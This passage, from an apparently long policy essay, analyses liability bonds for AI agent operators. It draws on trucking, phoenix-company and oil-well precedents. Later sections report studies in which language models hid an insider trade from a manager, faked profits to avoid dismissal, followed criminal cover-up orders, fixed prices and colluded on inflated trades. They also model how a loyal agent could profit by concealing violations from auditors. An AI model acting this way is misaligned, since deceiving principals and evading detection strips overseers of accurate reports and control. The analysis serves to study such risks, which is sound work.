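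The name matters for careless operators too. In the earlier model of precautions, with good controls (k = 0.5 per $1,000) and a 10% initial risk, the owner of the fresh shell would spend about $1,400 and leave a 4.9% risk, while the owner with the valuable name would spend about $4,600 and leave a 1% risk.

If the agent does $500,000 of harm, the owner of the established company would abandon it too, because keeping it going means paying another $450,000, while abandoning it costs only $201,000. The threat of losing $200,000 of reputation may deter a violation, but that loss compensates nobody, so it can't replace a bond. V also counts only if the owner really loses it, and he may be able to sell the company before the violation comes to light or quietly invite his old customers to the new one.

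### Bonds released before the harm surfaces

The thirty-day wait before withdrawal in Hua and colleagues' system is long enough to discover a deleted database, which the customer will probably notice the next morning, but it may be far too short to discover stolen data. The Australian government learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal after 83 days, by which time a shell company could have taken its money back and dissolved.

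Suppose a violation takes 90 days on average to surface, with the same chance of surfacing each day until it does. The table shows what the owner of the fresh shell expects to lose if the violation happens on the last day of work, and what the lock costs an honest operator that pays 10% a year for capital.

| Lock after the last job | Chance that the harm surfaces in time | Fresh shell's expected loss | Cost to an honest operator |
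|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | $11,600 | $400 |
| 180 days | 86% | $35,300 | $2,500 |
| One year | 98% | $40,100 | $5,000 |

Extending the lock from 30 days to 180 triples the expected loss for about $2,100. Adding another six months costs more than that and adds less than $5,000 of deterrence. The best period depends on the promise, so an agent that handles personal data should have a longer lock than one that books flights. A contract could also release the bond in stages, but this would leave less money for a victim who discovers the harm late.

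### Bonds for Texas oil wells

For decades, some oil companies have disappeared before paying for the damage they caused. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak. An orphan well is an unplugged well without "a responsible and solvent operator", as an oil executive put it in Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025). The government often pays to plug these wells.

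A 2001 Texas law required all producers to post bonds or similar guarantees. Starting in March 2002, each firm had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this timing to separate the effect of the bond from changes in the oil market.

In the year the rule took effect, 14.9% of producers left the industry, up from 9.2% the year before. Nearly all the increase came from small firms. The exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of producers, and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. Small firms that stayed produced about 5% less once they needed a bond, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

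The damage also fell. According to Boomhower's online appendix, departing firms left about 0.025 orphan wells for each lease they operated, down from about 0.08. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by about two-thirds. These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, so they are less secure than the results on exit. But blowouts still fell by about half relative to neighbouring Louisiana, and the other Texas rules that changed around the same time were mainly procedural.

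Some of the firms that left may have had owners who carried on under another name. State records link 1,175 of the 10,489 producers to at least one other, and the results hardly changed when Boomhower counted linked producers as one firm. This suggests that name changes don't explain the results, but the records would omit any connection an owner chose to hide.

Texas shows that a bond can do a lot of good even if it covers only part of the harm. Many bonds cover a much smaller part. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of plugging costs in 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds were too small to cover the average orphan well. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen on drillers that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020, found that the drillers had bought $281 million in bonds but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion.

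An owner can also pass on the liability by selling the asset to someone else's financially weak company. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, follows hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and low-value wells tended to go to smaller firms. NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some sales make sense because a small firm with low costs can keep a marginal well going. But we would also expect this pattern if large firms were selling wells to buyers who would never pay for the clean-up.

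An operator whose agent has been copying customer records for months could sell the business to a thinly funded buyer before anyone finds out. The seller's bond should therefore stay locked to cover violations from before the sale, and the buyer should post its own bond before the agent does another job. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage similarly recommends adequate bonding from the start of a well's life.

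### Chameleon carriers and phoenix companies

In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Federal regulators had ordered the carrier off the road two months earlier, but it was operating under a new identity. The American industry calls such firms chameleon carriers. At the time, a banned carrier could reapply online with the same name, address and phone number, and the regulator had no process for detecting this.

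Some carriers made little effort to hide their past. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 20 coach companies that were probably reincarnations of banned ones. One in California had left a fine of about $5,000 unpaid, and GAO found the old company's brochures and business cards on the new company's counter. In the walk-away condition, S was close to zero and the owner had not paid the penalty in advance, so even a small fine was worth escaping.

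GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) compared new applicants' registration details with those of every carrier registered since 1974. It flagged applicants whose details matched those of an older carrier with a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. The number flagged rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, when they made up about 1.7% of new applicants. Of the flagged carriers, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new carriers.

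The crash figures show that a carrier's old record still predicts crashes after its name changes, so discarding that record loses useful information. They don't show that changing names makes a carrier more dangerous, since GAO had picked out carriers whose predecessors had something to hide. FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies*, citing GAO, puts the toll from 2005 to 2010 at 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries. It attributes these to chameleon carriers, although GAO had identified only suspected chameleons.

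*The Economic Impacts of Potential Illegal Phoenix Activity* (PwC, 2018), a report for the Australian tax office and two other government agencies, estimated the direct cost of such behaviour across Australia at between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in the 2015–16 financial year. Unpaid suppliers, workers and the tax office bore that cost. The range is wide because, as the title suggests, the estimate covers suspected activity, and an honest business failure can look much the same from outside. Most of these creditors held no collateral, so the figure is some evidence of how readily owners abandon debts but little evidence of how they would behave after posting a bond.

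### Cheap names online

Registering a company takes some paperwork, but an online account or a blockchain wallet costs almost nothing to replace. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this affects reputation when people repeatedly meet strangers and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can drop a name and return as a newcomer.

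If established players treated newcomers as well as they treat each other, a cheat could start again under a new name and lose nothing. So newcomers have to put up with worse treatment until they have built a record. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement does substantially better while names are free. Charging for names would help, but the fee could shut out people who can't afford it.

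A refundable bond is a gentler form of dues, because an honest operator gets it back. To deter a $60,000 gain at an 80% chance of forfeiture, B + S + V has to reach $75,000. With S at $1,000, a newcomer whose name is worth nothing would need a $74,000 bond, and an operator whose name is worth $30,000 would need a $44,000 bond. The bond should stay above zero even as the name gains value, so that victims have something to claim. It should also go back up when a company changes owners, or phoenix operators will buy old companies with clean records.

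Many bonding rules require larger bonds from known offenders. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) reports that a producer on US federal land must post at least $500,000 to cover all its wells in a state, and that regulators may require more if it has a history of violations. This makes sense if the offender can't start over under a new name. But if an extra $100,000 bond costs it $10,000 a year in capital and a new company costs $1,000, it has a good reason to form one. To remove that incentive, regulators would have to require as much from newcomers as from known offenders, which is hard on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

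### Tracing owners and making them pay

The alternative is to make names hard to replace by linking them to people. Since 2021 Australia has required company directors to hold an identification number that they keep for life, so that a director of five failed companies can't pass as five different people. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar system for the internet, in which an issuer gives each person only one lasting pseudonym without anyone learning whose it is. An owner could still pay someone else to apply, as with a registry of agents.

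Matching records is cheaper. At GAO's urging, the American regulator developed a screening method much like GAO's own, and by February 2016 it was checking all new carriers. A registry of AI agents could compare addresses, owners, the source of the bond money, and perhaps the agents' instructions and logs. Matching works best on owners who hide carelessly, like the one with the brochures. It also flags innocent people, because carriers sometimes re-register for reasons such as divorce, a death or a move, as GAO notes. A match should therefore lead to questions or a larger bond rather than an automatic ban.

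Tracing is more useful if the law then makes the owner or the new company pay the old company's debts. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold shareholders liable for a company's wrongs. Shavell thinks extending liability reduces risk to the extent that the people it reaches have their own assets and can control the injurer; a phoenix operator's owner has that control.

Suppose the harm is $500,000, and after a proven violation a court has a 20% chance of connecting the owner to it and making him pay the $450,000 above the bond. The fresh shell's expected loss rises from $40,800 to $112,800, well above the $60,000 gain, so the authorities would not have to trace every owner. But if the owner has only $100,000, he is judgment-proof for most of the harm, as the company was. The expected loss is then $56,800, and the violation is still profitable.

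Proving the connection can also take a long time. In 2012 it was unclear whether American truck regulators had to meet a state or a federal standard to show that one carrier was the continuation of another, so they gathered evidence for both. Personal liability may also deter honest directors, because their companies can fail after an accident too. A narrower rule would apply only where the same people reopened the same business and left a proven claim unpaid. Australia took a step toward such a rule in 2020 with a law against moving assets out of a company to keep them from its creditors.

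### Sureties as inspectors

A small operator that can't lock up $74,000 might pay a surety, a firm that agrees to pay the victims if the operator breaks its promise. Like the bail bond dealers described earlier, the surety loses money when a client defaults, so it has reason to find out who owns the company, whether the owners have abandoned other companies, and what the agent is allowed to do.

Suppose an approval step lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to 2%, and the chance of proving one is 80%. On a $74,000 bond, the surety's expected payout falls from about $5,900 to about $1,200. If the surety can check that the step is running, it can pass on the saving through a lower premium, which gives the operator a reason to add the step if it costs less than about $4,700. If the surety can't check, adding the step doesn't lower the premium.

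Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. In the earlier paper he describes a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. With its own money at risk, the utility might have paid for more inspections and better training, but once insured it may not. An AI operator's permissions and approval steps are fairly easy to check automatically, which counts in favour of sureties. How carefully its staff read alerts is harder to check, like the quality of the utility's training.

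A surety can also make things worse, because the owner no longer funds the bond. A phoenix operator could pay a $2,000 premium, take the $60,000 and leave the surety to pay the claim. Sureties usually guard against this by requiring the client to repay them, and they may ask the owners of a small company for personal guarantees. A personal guarantee makes the owner liable by contract, so no court has to pierce the corporate veil, but it is worth only as much as the owner has.

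*Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of Boomhower's study, explains that in Texas, insurers based the premium for a guarantee on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage. The firms with the worst environmental records left the market. This fits the idea of sureties as inspectors, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inspection and how much from weak firms leaving because of the bond's cost.

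The firms driven out may include harmless ones. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses, though the expected loss is only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant carefully.

The same thing could happen to a two-person firm with a useful agent that earns $5,000 a year. A $74,000 cash bond would cost it $7,400 a year at 10%, so it would never open. If the firm had a 1% chance of committing a violation, a surety that could verify its honesty would expect to pay out only about $600 and could charge slightly more. But if one applicant in ten were a phoenix operator certain to break its promise, and the surety couldn't tell which, its average payout would be about $6,500. The phoenix operator would be willing to pay a premium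 that high, but the honest firm couldn't afford it either.

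## Agents that treat their operator's losses as their own

In the arrangements described so far, an operator, surety or platform restricts the agent to avoid losing money. A bond could also influence the agent's own choices if the agent cared about its operator's money. An agent that treated its operator's $100,000 bond as its own would have something to lose, unlike the penniless person in Shavell's model.

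### Money, instructions and interests

An operator-loyal agent counts its operator's gains and losses as reasons for its own choices. Let w be the weight that the agent gives to each dollar its operator gains or loses, and V the value in dollars that it places on getting its task done by breaking the promise. If a violation earns the operator G and costs it the bond B with probability d, the agent commits the violation when

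V + w · (G − d · B) > 0.

If w is zero, the size of the bond makes no difference. Suppose G is $20,000, B is $100,000 and d is 0.4, so the operator would lose $20,000 on average. If V is $5,000, the agent holds back when w is 1. When w is 0.1, the agent counts the operator's loss as only $2,000 and goes ahead.

People also call an agent loyal when it follows its operator's instructions, or when it serves its operator's considered interests, meaning what the operator would want after careful thought with all the facts. These kinds of loyalty can lead to different choices. Suppose an airline tells its booking agent to get a valued customer onto a full flight, and has posted a bond that it forfeits if the agent cancels anyone's ticket without consent. An agent loyal to the airline's money compares the extra revenue with the expected forfeiture. An agent loyal to instructions does what the airline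 wrote, so the bond affects its choice only if it affected those instructions. An agent that serves considered interests might decide that the airline cares more about its passengers' trust than about either sum, and would probably ask a manager.

The bond directly affects an agent's choice only if the agent aims to protect its operator's money. An agent that serves its operator's considered interests gives the bond only as much weight as the operator would want, which may be very little if the operator is rich or complicit.

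In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that computer scientists' work on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, has left out the legal duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They want developers to add these duties but would manage agents through software design instead of incentives and penalties.

### Why a loyal agent might hide a violation

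*Law-Following AI 4* (O'Keefe 2022) warns against relying on vicarious liability to control AI agents, even loyal ones. An agent that wants to benefit its principal will try to reduce the principal's expected liability. It can do this by obeying the law or by avoiding detection, and a capable agent may often prefer to avoid detection when obeying would get in the way of its task.

In the example above, with V at zero and w at 1, the agent keeps its promise because an expected forfeiture of $40,000 outweighs a gain of $20,000. Suppose it can now spend $2,000 of the operator's money on concealment that lowers d to 0.1. The expected forfeiture falls to $10,000, so the agent breaks the promise and conceals the breach, for an expected net gain to the operator of $8,000.

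Raising the bond B above $180,000 can deter the agent again, because the violation is then unprofitable even with this concealment. But a larger bond also makes it worth spending more on concealment. Spending the $2,000 saves the operator $28,000 on average with a $100,000 bond and $58,000 with a $200,000 bond. The table therefore also includes a more elaborate method that costs $15,000 and lowers d to 0.01.

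| What the agent does | Operator's average gain, $100,000 bond | $200,000 bond | $600,000 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Breaks it openly | −$20,000 | −$60,000 | −$220,000 |
| Breaks it and spends $2,000 on hiding | $8,000 | −$2,000 | −$42,000 |
| Breaks it and spends $15,000 on hiding | $4,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |

Doubling the bond to $200,000 makes the agent switch to the better method of hiding. The agent keeps the promise only if the bond exceeds $500,000. If any affordable method lowered d to zero, no bond would be large enough.

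Accidents are harder still, because the agent doesn't choose to commit the violation. Suppose it deletes a customer's files by mistake under the $200,000 bond. The operator loses $80,000 on average if the agent does nothing, but only $22,000 if it uses the $2,000 method of hiding. Some operators would rather not look for violations, and a loyal agent might act on that preference without being told.

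One remedy is to make the operator forfeit more when the agent hides a violation. If concealment tripled the $100,000 forfeiture, the $2,000 method would cost the operator $32,000 on average, and the agent would keep its promise. The $15,000 method would cost only $18,000 on average, though, so an agent that could use it would still break its promise.

O'Keefe gives three more reasons. First, legal scholars disagree about when a principal is liable for an AI agent. A bond largely avoids this problem because the operator agrees in advance to pay. Second, vicarious liability constrains an AI agent less than a human one, who would also be personally liable. Third, and most decisive in his view, to estimate its principal's liability an agent must already be able to judge whether an action breaks the law, so it would be simpler to have it act on that judgment directly.

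This applies even more clearly to bonds, whose promises are easier to interpret than laws. An agent that can work out that paying account 183509 would forfeit the bond can simply not make the payment. O'Keefe's claim that the direct approach is "strictly better" is too strong, because it holds only if developers can make an agent obey rules at least as reliably as they can make it care about money. A flat prohibition also doesn't indicate which violations would be the most serious.

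### Do agents respond to a penalty on their firm?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents care about penalties on their operator. In the study, twelve language models acted as a purchasing assistant at a medium-sized firm, with instructions to keep costs down. An employee asked the assistant to choose a toner cartridge supplier. The cheapest charged $2,800, but a state environmental rule favoured certified suppliers, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200.

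In some runs the prompt also said that the firm might be fined $2,400 with an audit "unlikely", $4,800 with an audit "possible", or $7,200 with an audit "likely". Okamoto and colleagues estimated the expected cost of these threats at roughly $480, $2,400 and $5,760, compared with the $2,400 the firm would save by buying from the cheapest supplier. The table shows how often the agents chose a certified supplier, with each model weighted equally.

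| Wording of the rule | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral information | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Explicitly optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

When the prompt called the rule optional, the agents behaved somewhat as if the firm's money were their own, paying for certification more often when the threatened fine was larger. An agent that cared only about the firm's money would have bought from the cheapest supplier whenever the fine was small or absent, but most agents didn't do so when the prompt stated the rule as a command.

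With neutral wording, mentioning a small fine lowered compliance from 70% to 45%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Telling an agent about a bond that is too small could likewise lower compliance. A plain command with no mention of a fine worked about as well as a command backed by the largest fine. An operator might therefore do best to forbid the action and leave the bond out of the prompt. The bond would then influence only the operator. Okamoto and colleagues give similar advice for the models that react worst to small fines.

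Each rate for a single model comes from at most 25 runs, and ten of the twelve models were open-weight ones that firms might choose for their low cost. The agents may also have taken a large fine and a likely audit as signs that the rule was important, without caring about the money.

The experiment also can't show whether agents would hide violations to avoid a fine, because it gave them no means of deceiving an auditor. The agents were mostly frank with the employee. In 96% of the 6,743 violations the researchers classified, the agent mentioned the rule, the audit or the fine while recommending an uncertified supplier.

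### Experiments in which agents deceived

An older experiment, from 2023, did find concealment. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model, trade shares for a firm whose management was pressing for better results. According to a summary by Okamoto and colleagues, the model made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Strong prohibitions in the prompt made the deception less common but did not eliminate it.

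More recent models have also misled their own firms. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models each acted as a company's financial manager and were warned that they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four reported the results correctly for two profitable years. In the three loss-making years that followed, each sometimes reported a false profit to the board.

In both experiments the agent deceived the people it worked for. This is hard to reconcile with loyalty to their considered interests, because a board that believes a failing company is profitable will make bad decisions. The later experiment also included a threat of dismissal, so it is impossible to tell whether the models were protecting the company's money or their own position.

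*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models that were told to protect a company's profitability, in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven of them did so systematically. The four that resisted were two older Claude models from Anthropic and OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2. Since the models had both a profit goal and someone telling them what to do, the results don't show whether they acted to protect profits or to follow orders.

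### Agents that pursue a target

Some agents break rules when they have a target to meet, even if nobody asks them to. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, such as setting wages or managing investments. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they took. In one set of cases about a limit on risky holdings, no model exceeded the limit when the user asked it to, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a target for returns.

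Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods and made their target harder every ten. In the wage-setting task, the last target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage in 47% to 100% of their decisions, while the other three never did. No model broke the rule when the target stayed at its original level.

This comparison is good evidence that the targets caused the violations. But the researchers raised the pressure until the agents could meet the target only by breaking the rule, so the violation rates don't show how often targets and rules would conflict in ordinary business. The researchers also didn't vary any penalty on the firm. Operators can still learn that an ambitious target may produce violations they didn't ask for.

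Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) simulated a coffee market in *CoffeeBench*, with AI agents running six firms that competed and traded with each other. They saw no misconduct when the agents were only trying to maximise profit. They then told the agents running two rival roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one of the roasters, proposed that the two sell each other goods at hugely inflated prices so that both could record the revenue.

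Whether the trade happened depended on the rival. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of GPT-6 Astra took part in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, although it had the same target. Three runs per pair are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the difference between taking part every time and never taking part is probably not due to chance.

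These agents did not look after their firm's money in any useful sense. In a variant with a profit target, two copies of GPT-6 Astra recorded paper profits by trading overpriced stock, and one of them then turned away real customers to keep that stock on its books. A bond might have little effect on such an agent unless forfeiting it lowered the profit figure the agent was trying to raise.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The audit warning may have worked by making detection seem more likely, as a bond with a high d would. But the ban worked too, so the agents may only have needed a reminder of the rule.

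Misconduct also varies between versions of a model. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, found that several Claude models lied about refunds or formed price cartels while running a vending business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next version only fixed prices, and less often, but the deception later returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that called for refunds.

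Not all the evidence shows that financial pressure makes agents dishonest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable increase in misleading messages from agents whose revenue had been falling over three days. But the estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from a 72% fall in the odds of such messages to more than a doubling. Some models may also act against their operator. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that assisted fraud, but also models that coached whistleblowers, which would usually cost an operator money.

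### Training agents to follow the law

Developers could instead train agents to obey the law whatever it costs the operator. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They call loyal agents without this limit "AI henchmen". In the earlier example, if breaking the promise was also illegal, a law-following agent would refuse whether d was 0.4 or 0.01, because hiding a violation lowers the operator's expected liability without making the action legal.

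O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about high-stakes settings such as government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from paying for unlawful acts. They present their proposal as a complement to developer and operator liability.

One objection is that laws are vague. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which is hard to do for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal language, and that future agents could look up statutes and consult lawyers in hard cases. This removes the need to translate laws into code, but lawyers often disagree, and an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use to a business. Vagueness matters less for a bonded promise that a computer can check, but the law covers harms that no simple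 promise could define, such as the defamation that Scott Shambaugh may have suffered.

It is also unclear which laws an agent should follow. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post in the series, O'Keefe explained that the proposal covers only a defined set of rules, not every law. A reader accepted that this removes some of the problems but still doubted that picking out laws would work better than teaching an agent what people want. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the further difficulty of how an agent could have legal duties without being a legal person.

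*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents should obey the law even when instructed not to. An operator would then be paying for an agent that might refuse its orders, sometimes wrongly, and an unscrupulous operator could retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. The law could also conflict with the bond. Suppose an agent has promised never to share customer records and a court orders it to hand some over. A law-following agent would comply and lose its operator's money, so the promise should make an exception for legal duties.

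Okamoto and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by telling their purchasing agents to follow all applicable laws whatever a user asked. The instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees. When the employee cited an urgent deadline and the fine was small, only one of the twelve models complied every time, and three never did. Training may work better than an instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the inflated trades in the coffee market without any instruction about the law, writing that it would not take part "whatever the target".

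### Loyalty when the agent cannot alter the log

O'Keefe's argument about evasion is weaker where the agent can do nothing to lower d. If d stays at 0.4, the expected loss on a $100,000 bond exceeds any gain to the operator below $40,000, so an agent that wants to protect the operator's money holds back even when nobody is watching. It would also have reason to take precautions that the operator could not easily take for it. It might check that it had the right file before deleting anything, or ask a customer to confirm a cancellation and log the reply. The logged reply would also prevent some false alarms.

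Hua and colleagues' signed checkpoints provide only part of this protection, because they can't expose a record that the agent falsified before the system logged it. The logging would have to run somewhere the agent couldn't access.

Some violations are harder to prove than others, even with an accurate log. A loyal agent that knew how the verifier worked could favour violations that leave no readable evidence, so its violations would probably be caught at lower rates than Hua and colleagues measured. Concern for the operator's money is therefore most likely to help with narrow promises, such as paying only approved accounts, where almost any violation shows up in the payment record.

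## Forfeiture as a filter on which models stay in use

To protect its operator's money, an agent has to know about the bond and predict what will happen if it breaks its promise. A bond can also reduce violations through selection, even when no agent has heard of it. If operators abandon the models that cost them money and keep the ones that don't, the average agent will break fewer promises next year, even though no model has changed its conduct. Unlike deterrence, which requires an agent or operator to foresee a loss and act differently, selection works because people replace or retrain the models that caused losses, whatever those models foresaw.

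Economists have long made this distinction about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whether or not anybody in them tried to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, although no driver chose it for the petrol. Arbel and colleagues similarly expect that badly organised companies run by AI agents would exhaust their money and computing power.

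### Agents that never heard of the fine

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether a fine can work on AI agents by selection alone. They ran groups of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts. In every round, each agent had to solve the same sum with five-digit numbers, and it earned 100 units of currency for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they adapted from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule.

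Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" appeared in the surviving prompts. Fear of the fine can't explain the rise, because no agent knew about the fine. Some of the rise may have come from the rewriting. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs that increase could be due to chance. The difference between 94% and 67% was only narrowly statistically significant.

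A second market had no fine for mistakes but charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10% even though wrong answers weren't rewarded. The model tends to get long sums wrong when it doesn't write out its working. Real operators pay for tokens on every task but forfeit a bond only occasionally, so computing bills may favour hasty agents even though forfeitures favour careful ones. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test the two charges together.

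The conditions for the fine were also unusually favorable. A computer marked every answer, and most of the original agents would have made a mistake within two rounds. Bonded agents break their promises much less often than that, and many of their violations go unproven.

### From a forfeiture to a change of model

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that choices by developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, ban or copy. A bond gives operators a financial reason to make such choices. Take an operator that forfeits $10,000 for each proven violation, with an attribution probability (d) of 0.5. Model A breaks its promise once in 100 tasks and model B once in 1,000. The expected forfeiture per task is

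model A: 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $50

model B: 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $5.

An operator that knows these figures will drop model A unless it earns over $45 more per task than model B. That threshold is too low if each violation does $10,000 of harm, because model A then does $90 more expected harm per task. If model A earned $60 more per task, the operator would keep using it even though the extra harm exceeded the extra earnings.

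The operator also needs a better model to switch to. Alchian compares competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. If the best model on the market breaks its promise once in 50 tasks, operators will keep using it as long as it makes them money.

The operator also won't know the violation rates at the start. Model A produces a proven violation about once in 200 tasks. An operator that runs 200 tasks a year has a 37% chance of getting through its first year with model A without a forfeiture, and a 10% chance of at least one with model B. After 1,000 tasks the difference would usually be obvious, with about five forfeitures from model A against one or none from model B. But this operator would need five years to run that many tasks, and the developers would probably have replaced both models by then.

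A surety can learn faster because it sees many operators' claims. If it covers 100 operators of this size, half of them on each model, it should see about 50 forfeitures a year from model A and five from model B. It can then charge more to cover model A, and a small operator can choose the better model without first losing any money. This only works if each claim lists the model, its version, the prompt and the tools, because a forfeiture proves that an agent broke a promise but doesn't show why. If the cause was a carelessly granted permission, switching models won't help, and the operator may replace the better model with a worse one.

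The developer, which posts no bond here, has a reason to retrain model A once customers start leaving or asking for a model that is cheaper to insure. It also needs records of what went wrong, which operators may not want to share.

### Violations that nobody proves

Model C breaks its promise as often as model A but leaves so little evidence that claimants prove only 5% of its violations. Its expected forfeiture is 0.01 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $5 per task.

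| Model | Violations per 1,000 tasks | Proven violations | Expected forfeiture per task | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | $50 | $100 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | $5 | $10 |
| C | 10 | 0.5 | $5 | $100 |

An operator looking at its losses would find model C as good as model B. Raising the bond doesn't separate them, since a bond ten times as large would cost $50 per task with either. If model C earns a dollar more because it skips some checks, operators will prefer it. Forfeiture therefore selects for models with few detected violations, which may not be the models with few violations. Alchian noted that trial and error can lead to the best choice only if people can classify each trial as a success or a failure, but here operators count a task as a success whenever a violation goes unnoticed.

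A model can become like model C without anyone intending it, and without the deliberate hiding a loyal agent might attempt. Suppose half of model A's violations are payments to unapproved accounts, which the log always shows, and half are cancellations without consent, which it never shows. The developer retrains the model on the proven violations until it makes 90% fewer of the bad payments. The retrained model commits 5.5 violations per 1,000 tasks instead of 10. Its expected forfeiture falls by 90%, to $5, but the expected harm falls by only 45%, to $55, so the forfeiture record makes the retraining look twice as effective as it was.

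Selection can also remove the models that report their own violations most fully. A version of model A that reported every violation would cost its operator $100 per task, so the operator would drop it first unless self-reporting earned a large discount.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a general version of this problem. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on a test score and another for its real value to the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of those in the final population. The actual growth may be smaller, because some beliefs from the other clusters also fit the definition of deceptive. The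 simulation uses random numbers, not AI systems, so it shows only that selecting on a score can spread harmful traits that raise the score.

Competition between actual language models can have a similar effect. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had pairs of agents bid for a client's work in 50 scenarios where the client couldn't see what either agent was able to do. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions, so this wasn't pure selection.

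People who study evolution disagree about how worried to be about this. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have warned that imperfect control over evolving AI systems will select for ways around the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that even people who breed AI systems deliberately can judge them only by their behaviour. They are also concerned that selecting for cognitive capacity may erode human control, according to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

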